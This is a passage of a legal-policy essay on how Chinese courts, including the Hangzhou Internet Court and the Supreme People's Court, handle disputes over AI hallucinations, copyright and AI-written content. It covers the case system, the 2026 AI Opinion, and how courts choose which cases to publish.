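Xiao replies that the measures must be proven effective as well as common, and that courts will raise the standard as the technology improves. The Peking University law professor Xue Jun told Xinhua that it would be unrealistic to hold developers responsible for the accuracy of everything, but that they cannot use this to excuse themselves from their duties. Both arguments depend on someone showing the court what better precautions were available, and a user claiming 9,999 yuan is unlikely to pay an expert to do that. As a partial remedy, 朱 (2026) proposes in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* that courts presume fault where the defendant was processing personal information, unless the company proves otherwise. This would not have helped Liang, who had asked about a university.

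The company has since adjusted its model's parameters to reduce hallucinations, according to 环球网. The judges in the Ultraman case treated a later fix as evidence that the platform could have acted sooner, but no account of Liang's case mentions a similar argument.

### Harm, and cases with real victims

Liang said that he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money on checking the facts and pursuing the claim. He produced no evidence of this, and the judges found that the false answer had not materially affected any decision about applications. That finding is unsurprising, since Liang had noticed the error during the conversation and 杭州日报 describes him as the elder brother of the student taking the entrance exam.

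This finding would have been enough to dismiss the claim. If the app had carried no warning, the company would have breached its duty to inform users and the court would presumably have found it at fault, but Liang would still have lost. The judges did not need the three duties to decide the case, so the duties are best read as guidance the court wanted to give.

A medical answer that injured someone would test that guidance properly. The victim could prove harm to their health, which the law protects more strongly than money. A general notice that content is for reference only might not be enough, given what the judges said about questions of personal safety. If the provider had moved into healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship, it would also have to meet higher technical requirements. The court would probably still call the chatbot a service, but its remark that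 generated information is not normally highly dangerous would do little to help the provider. 宋 and 王 regard it as an open question what further safeguards providers owe to children, the elderly and other vulnerable people. Guo Bing, a data-law scholar at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University, told 环球网 that providers should apply the accuracy rules more strictly in medicine and law, but that users should do most of the checking. It is difficult to see how patients could do that, since they ask because they don't know the answer.

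The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court ordered a search platform's operator to apologise in writing to a man named Li for damaging his reputation, according to 工人日报's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担* (2026). When Li searched for himself on the platform, its AI answer falsely stated that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion, next to a photograph of him in work clothes. He complained by email without result, then sued. *AI凭空编造获刑信息，平台竟回应AI幻觉难以避免* (第一帮帮团, 2026) names Baidu as the loser in what appears to be the same case, and reports its defence that hallucinations are hard to avoid.

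The results are easy to reconcile, because Li's reputation is one of the personal rights that Liang could not invoke, and the operator had ignored Li's complaint. A provider that fails to act after such a notice is also liable under the 2026 AI Opinion, according to 央视新闻's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担* (2026). The reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Nanjing judges called the operator a producer and publisher of content, with a heightened duty to review it, while the Hangzhou judges had stressed how little a provider can control. An AI answer built from search results gives its operator more to check than a free conversation does, but the Hangzhou company also used retrieval.

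### How the court and the press presented it

In a commentary in 人民法院报, Xiao writes of giving equal weight to development and safety, and of combining innovation with the protection of rights. Xiao also tells the public that chatbots are aids for writing and looking things up, and that people should not treat them as authorities or let them make decisions. Xiao wants publicity about cases to teach people to doubt AI output. The release also includes the duties that protect users, but the company won and the court found that it had met all of them, so readers learn little about what would count as a breach.

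English-language press reports mentioned the provider's duties, but their headlines or opening lines overstated what the court had decided. Li Shigong (2026), in *Can you sue AI for lying* in Beijing Review, answers the headline's question with "A landmark ruling says no". Liang did sue the company, and the court examined his claim on its merits. He lost because the court found neither fault nor harm, and a user who can prove both may win. Li Jiaohao (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, writes that the court was "shielding developers from liability for machine-generated falsehoods", which is also too broad. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* correctly says in its subheading that developers are not automatically responsible, but then calls the ruling a precedent, although typical cases are not precedents.

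The Hangzhou court held nobody liable, but in August 2026 机型实测站, an account on the news portal Sina, told employers that the court had decided the case that month and that users, platforms and developers must all answer for AI errors. The point that users can be liable for what they publish comes from a different case, in which Hangzhou's Binjiang District Court ordered a blogger to pay 30,000 yuan for an AI-written article that invented a corporate affiliation.

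## How courts and companies use the releases

A judge in Chengdu or Wuhan who hears a dispute like Liang's does not have to follow the Hangzhou judgment. Three sets of rules from the Supreme People's Court determine which earlier cases a Chinese judge must consider: the 2010 rules on guiding cases, a 2020 opinion on searching for similar cases, and the rules of the People's Court Case Database, which opened in February 2024.

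### What a judge has to consult

The Supreme People's Court issues guiding cases (指导性案例), which other courts are expected to consult in similar disputes. The 2010 rules use the words 应当参照, roughly "should refer to". This comes close to a duty to follow, because a judge has to respond in the judgment when a party relies on a guiding case. Reference cases (参考案例) are those in the national database. Judges must search the database and consult any similar cases they find. They may cite both kinds of case in their reasoning, but they must base the decision itself on the law.

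For everything else, the 2020 opinion sets an order of search and leaves the judge free to disagree.

| Case | Who selects it | What other judges must do |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding case | Supreme People's Court | Refer to it in similar disputes |
| Reference case | Supreme People's Court, for its database | Search for it and consult it |
| Typical case or judgment of the Supreme People's Court | Supreme People's Court | May consult it |
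| Reference case or judgment of the provincial high court | Provincial high court | May consult it |
| Judgment of the court one level up, or of the judge's own court | Nobody | May consult it |
| Typical case from some other first-instance court | That court | Nothing |

Publishing a first-instance judgment as a typical case therefore gives it publicity but no extra authority. Of Hangzhou's two AI cases, only the Ultraman ruling has local standing, because the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court decided the appeal. Basic-level courts in the city should find that ruling when they search the judgments of the court above them. Nobody appealed in Liang's case, so the "AI hallucination" judgment lacks this standing.

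China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Copyright* describes typical cases as a guide for lower courts and the public, which is true of the Supreme People's Court's typical cases. The internet courts, however, are on the lowest tier and have no lower courts to guide. The commentary also sensibly warns that Beijing's eight AI cases may have limited authority, apart from two that the Supreme People's Court had designated as typical.

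The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court has a better claim to influence. It ruled against a fintech company that had dismissed Zhou, a worker who checked the accuracy of AI answers. Zhou had refused a demotion and a pay cut after the company told him that AI could replace him. Zhang (2026) reports in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify* that the court wanted its judgment seen as an "exemplary case" that could guide future rulings. Basic-level courts in Hangzhou will probably follow the judgment because the parties before them can appeal to that court, but courts elsewhere are free to ignore it.

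### How a local case gains weight

The Hangzhou Internet Court's clearest example of promotion is *Huatai v. Daotong*, a 2018 copyright suit. Huatai, a Hangzhou media company, accused Daotong, a Shenzhen technology company, of posting its material online without permission. A web page is easy to change or delete, so Huatai had an outside platform capture the page and compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The platform then stored the hash on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite.

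According to China Justice Observer's *SPC Ten Typical Cases involving the Internet (2021)* (2021), this was China's first case to use blockchain technology for depositing evidence. The judges examined three things:

- whether the platform was qualified to keep such evidence;
- whether the technology that captured the page was credible;
- whether the stored record was complete and unaltered.

They then accepted the record under the Electronic Signature Law. The check on the capture matters most because a blockchain can show that a file hasn't changed since it was stored, but not that the file was a true copy of the page.

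The Supreme People's Court named the case one of its ten typical internet cases on 31 May 2021, which moved it from the bottom of the table to the third row. The selection confirmed an existing practice, because the September 2018 rules that set out the internet courts' eleven kinds of dispute had also told those courts to accept blockchain evidence that a party can show to be authentic. The 2026 AI Opinion takes a similar approach. As the law professor Sun Haoliang (2026) explains in *规则转译*, judges should look mainly at whether the data were authentic before they went onto the blockchain and whether the platform is reliable.

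The database now offers a more direct route, because judges throughout the country must consult its cases when they hear similar ones. 吴 reports that it includes eight data and algorithm cases from the Guangzhou Internet Court. It is unclear whether either of Hangzhou's two AI judgments has entered the database or a national list, so a lawyer who wants to rely on one should check. Other honours matter less. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences included one Guangzhou ruling in a list of ten outstanding AI cases, but judges do not have to consult an academic list. That ruling went against a man who had used an AI tool to expand about 1,700 characters of false allegations against a company into an article of some 10,000.

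A local ruling can also lose importance when a higher-ranking case addresses the same issue. Hangzhou's 2018 Taobao judgment protected a platform's data product under unfair competition law. In August 2025 the Supreme People's Court issued six guiding cases, its first on data rights, summarised in CMS's *China’s Supreme Court releases six Guiding Cases on data rights*. In one, the court held that a company had competed unfairly by scraping another platform's short videos, user data and comments on a large scale. In another, a platform that helped users transfer their own data from a competitor was not liable, because the users had explicitly agreed and the processing stayed within reasonable bounds. A lawyer arguing a scraping case today would cite these cases first and Taobao, if at all, as background.

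### The product-review case

In May 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court publicised a ruling on AI-written product reviews. Two companies ran a tool that wrote recommendation posts and travel guides in the style of a well-known social media platform. The platform, which requires users to share real experiences, sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition. The court ordered the companies to pay 100,000 yuan (Jiang, 2026, *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*).

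The companies argued that they offered a neutral tool. Zhang Zongbin, an assistant judge, answered that neutral technology can be used in ways that are not neutral. The tool encouraged people to publish posts that were not based on real experience, and the companies sold memberships for 40 to 168 yuan. EHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* adds that the tool's menus used names associated with the platform it targeted. In the Ultraman appeal, the same court had rejected a claim of unfair competition, partly because the defendant's platform produced Ultraman only when users supplied the character. Here, the companies had aimed their service at one platform from the start.

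Zhang Zongbin also said providers should remind users of the limits of AI-generated content, forbid its use for false information, and comply with the rules of specific platforms. The last of these goes beyond anything in the Internet Court's two AI judgments. It could turn one company's community guidelines into a standard of care for outsiders who never agreed to them.

Neither account names the court of first instance. It may have been the Internet Court, since appeals from there go to the intermediate court and the Ultraman suit combined the same two claims. Without confirmation, the ruling should not count as one of the Internet Court's.

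### The 2026 AI Opinion

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued the 2026 AI Opinion, which gives national guidance in 24 articles on many of the questions that the Hangzhou judgments had raised. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinion is a judicial policy document. It creates no new law and ranks below a formal judicial interpretation, but it carries considerable authority in practice. A judge in any province will look to it before a Hangzhou press release.

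| Issue | Hangzhou Internet Court | 2026 AI Opinion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Fault, in both AI cases | Fault, unless a statute provides otherwise | Matched |
| Provider's duty after notice | Ultraman: a platform may be liable even before notice if it should have known | For personality rights, a provider is liable if it fails to act promptly after notice | Changed |
| Copyright infringement by AI output | Ultraman: business model, users' role, profit, precautions | Much the same factors | Matched |
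| AI products | A chatbot is a service | Product liability for physical products; in principle, fault for generative AI | Matched |
| Training on copyright works | Ultraman: may be fair use, in a side remark | No rule | Left open |

*最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (Supreme People's Court, 2026) lists factors for judges to weigh when they assess fault, including how autonomous and transparent the system is, what the provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible. The last factor is closer to Cheng Xiao's test than to the market average that 宋 and 王 found in Liang's case, so a provider may find it harder to defend itself by pointing to equally careless competitors.

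The notice rules change most for false statements about people. Under Article 7, a victim must send preliminary evidence and proof of identity, and the provider must then stop generating the infringing content. The victim need not supply a web address because, as Sun points out, the old remedy of deleting a page at a known address does not work for a chatbot that stores no such page. If a user has maliciously steered the model, the provider may also have to block the instructions that produced the content.

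Zhou Jiahai, who heads the Supreme People's Court's research office, told 央视新闻 that providers need not act until they receive notice because they cannot know in advance what every user will type, and there is too much output to check item by item. The Ultraman judges reasoned similarly about screening but still held the platform liable. The Opinion has no separate article on obvious infringements, but 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), an account of the drafting, reports that the Supreme People's Court's adjudication committee would not rule out liability under Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which covers providers that knew or should have known of an infringement. The Ultraman platform would therefore probably be held liable again.

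The Opinion also changes the burden of proof in copyright cases. 中国青年报's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) quotes Li Jian, a division head at the Supreme People's Court, on how this works. The rights-holder must first show that the AI generated the content and that it is substantially similar to the work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence of its training data, its training process and how the model runs. Open-source developers get more protection, and those who provide code modules free of charge and disclose their functions and risks may escape liability for what others do with the modules. The judges in the Ultraman case had made a similar distinction.

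In Sun's reading, even high-risk uses of generative AI in medicine or finance stay under fault liability, with a higher duty of care. A patient misled by a chatbot would still have to prove that the provider was careless. Self-driving cars come under product liability. The law professor Shen Weixing told CCTV News (央视新闻) that in accidents involving driver assistance, drivers, producers and sellers share the damages according to their responsibility, or equally if their shares can't be determined.

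The matches do not show that the drafters took their rules from Hangzhou, because fault was already the default in the Civil Code and they could have reached the same result from the Code alone. They reviewed rulings in the national database, questions that judges had submitted to an official question-and-answer service, foreign law, and the views of local courts, companies and scholars. 人民法院报 mentions the "AI hallucination" case alongside one in which a provider was held liable for an invented criminal charge, but only as two rulings that drew wide public attention.

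The Opinion sets no rule on training with copyright works because the issue remained too contentious. 第一财经's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026) reports both sides from the drafters' commentary. Supporters of fair use compare training to human learning, say that it rarely reproduces a work, and argue that developers cannot realistically get permission from so many scattered owners. Opponents reply that models sometimes do reproduce works or compete with them, that commercial and non-commercial training differ, and that the Copyright Law's list of exceptions cannot be read to include training. The Hangzhou court sided with the supporters in a remark in the Ultraman case. The Opinion does set a rule for personal information. Developers may generally train on information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope, unless the person has expressly refused. They need consent where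 the law requires it because the effect on the person is significant.

The drafters also left open whether AI output can have copyright, although the first of the Beijing court's eight typical cases was a ruling that it can. Until there is more agreement, they plan to guide judges on both questions through reference cases and answers to judges' queries. A local judgment on training could therefore still have national influence, but it would first have to be added to the database.

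### What companies do with the cases

Companies have less reason than judges to care about a ruling's formal rank. A provider based in Hangzhou wants to know what the local judges are likely to do, and one published ruling helps. In August 2026 the law firm King & Wood Mallesons launched a "China AI case map" (*金杜“中国AI案例地图”现已上线*, 2026). It collects judgments already in force on copyright, personality rights and hallucination, which the firm recommends as useful to the industry.

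But detailed advice tends to follow the national documents. CMS tells clients to use the guiding cases as benchmarks when they revise policies, draft contracts and plan for disputes. In one guiding case, the court held that an education platform needed only a user's mobile number and could not force people to state their occupation or level of English. CMS therefore advises companies to check their sign-up forms for questions that users cannot skip. After the 2026 AI Opinion, Zhao advised companies to document where their training data came from and how they developed their models, because a court may ask. How a company responds to complaints may also affect its liability.

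There is little evidence that companies have rewritten their terms of use or warnings because of a Hangzhou release. The only known changes are ones the two defendants made after they were sued, so they don't show that anyone acted on a release. A new disclaimer on a competitor's chatbot would also be weak evidence, because the company that Liang sued had displayed several disclaimers before any court ruled.

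### A study of the courts and AI patents

*司法赋能、数字治理与企业智能化技术创新* (Jiang Pengcheng and Jiang Hongli, 2026) examines whether internet courts encourage companies to innovate in AI. It compares listed companies in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, before and after each city's court opened, with companies in other cities over the same years. The sample covers 32,031 company-years from 2010 to 2022 and excludes financial firms. The paper measures innovation as the natural logarithm of one plus the number of a company's AI invention patents.

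The paper's main estimate is 0.114, with a standard error of 0.039. Since e^0.114 is about 1.12, one plus the number of patents rose by about 12 per cent. The paper converts this to a rise of 38.21 per cent over the sample mean, but the figures it gives for that calculation, 0.1208 and 0.337, yield about 36 per cent. Elsewhere it puts the mean at 0.377, which would yield about 32 per cent. Given these inconsistencies, the 12 per cent figure is safer.

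Even that estimate depends on the method. It falls to 0.056, significant only at the 10 per cent level, when Jiang and Jiang control for other digital policies and drop their comparison within provinces. It rises to 0.559 when they use an instrumental variable based on each city's distance from the main fibre-optic network. With only three treated cities, the courts' effect is also hard to separate from that of other changes in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou after 2017.

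The study measures the opening of the courts and has no variable for what they published. It suggests that published rulings on data might give companies clearer expectations, but its tests concern finance and the growth of local AI industries. The data end in 2022, before either of Hangzhou's two AI releases, and the result holds when the study leaves out Hangzhou companies. The finding most relevant to publication is that the effect was larger in provinces whose courts already ranked high for transparency in 2016 (0.175 against 0.047). That ranking predates all three internet courts, so it cannot reflect their typical cases.

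### Who chooses the cases

The main objection to all these releases is that a court decides which of its cases the public sees, and often publishes only a summary. Guangzhou's figures suggest how much this can hide. In 2025 the court there accepted nearly 600 suits from claimants suing in bulk over AI-generated pictures, and commercial enforcement companies brought seventy per cent of them, according to 吴. The court says people who hoard AI pictures to sue for profit do not deserve its support. Someone who knew Chinese AI litigation only from the typical cases courts publish, which involve people such as voice actors and bloggers, would not know about these bulk suits.

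Because the court published only a summary in its "AI hallucination" release, lawyers advising on the duty of care in the first weeks afterwards had to rely on the court's own account of its reasoning.

The defence of early examples is that they help people when no statute covers their problem. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, recalls that before the 2026 AI Opinion victims often struggled to enforce their rights because there were no clear rules. Fang, a professor in Hangzhou, thinks the Opinion offers far more guidance than single cases could, but still finds it hard to apply when deciding what counts as fault and how far open-source developers are exempt. Sun also expects typical cases to fill in the detail.

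This defence is convincing for the first case on a question, when even a partial account is better than none, but it is weaker once courts have ruled both ways. A company that read only the Hangzhou release might think its disclaimers protect it, while one that knew only of the case about the invented criminal charge might think it is liable for every false answer. Publishing full judgments with the names removed would help with the problem of summaries, and would take little extra work because the judges have already written them. Selection is harder to fix because the court would also have to publish, or at least count, the cases it does not consider instructive.
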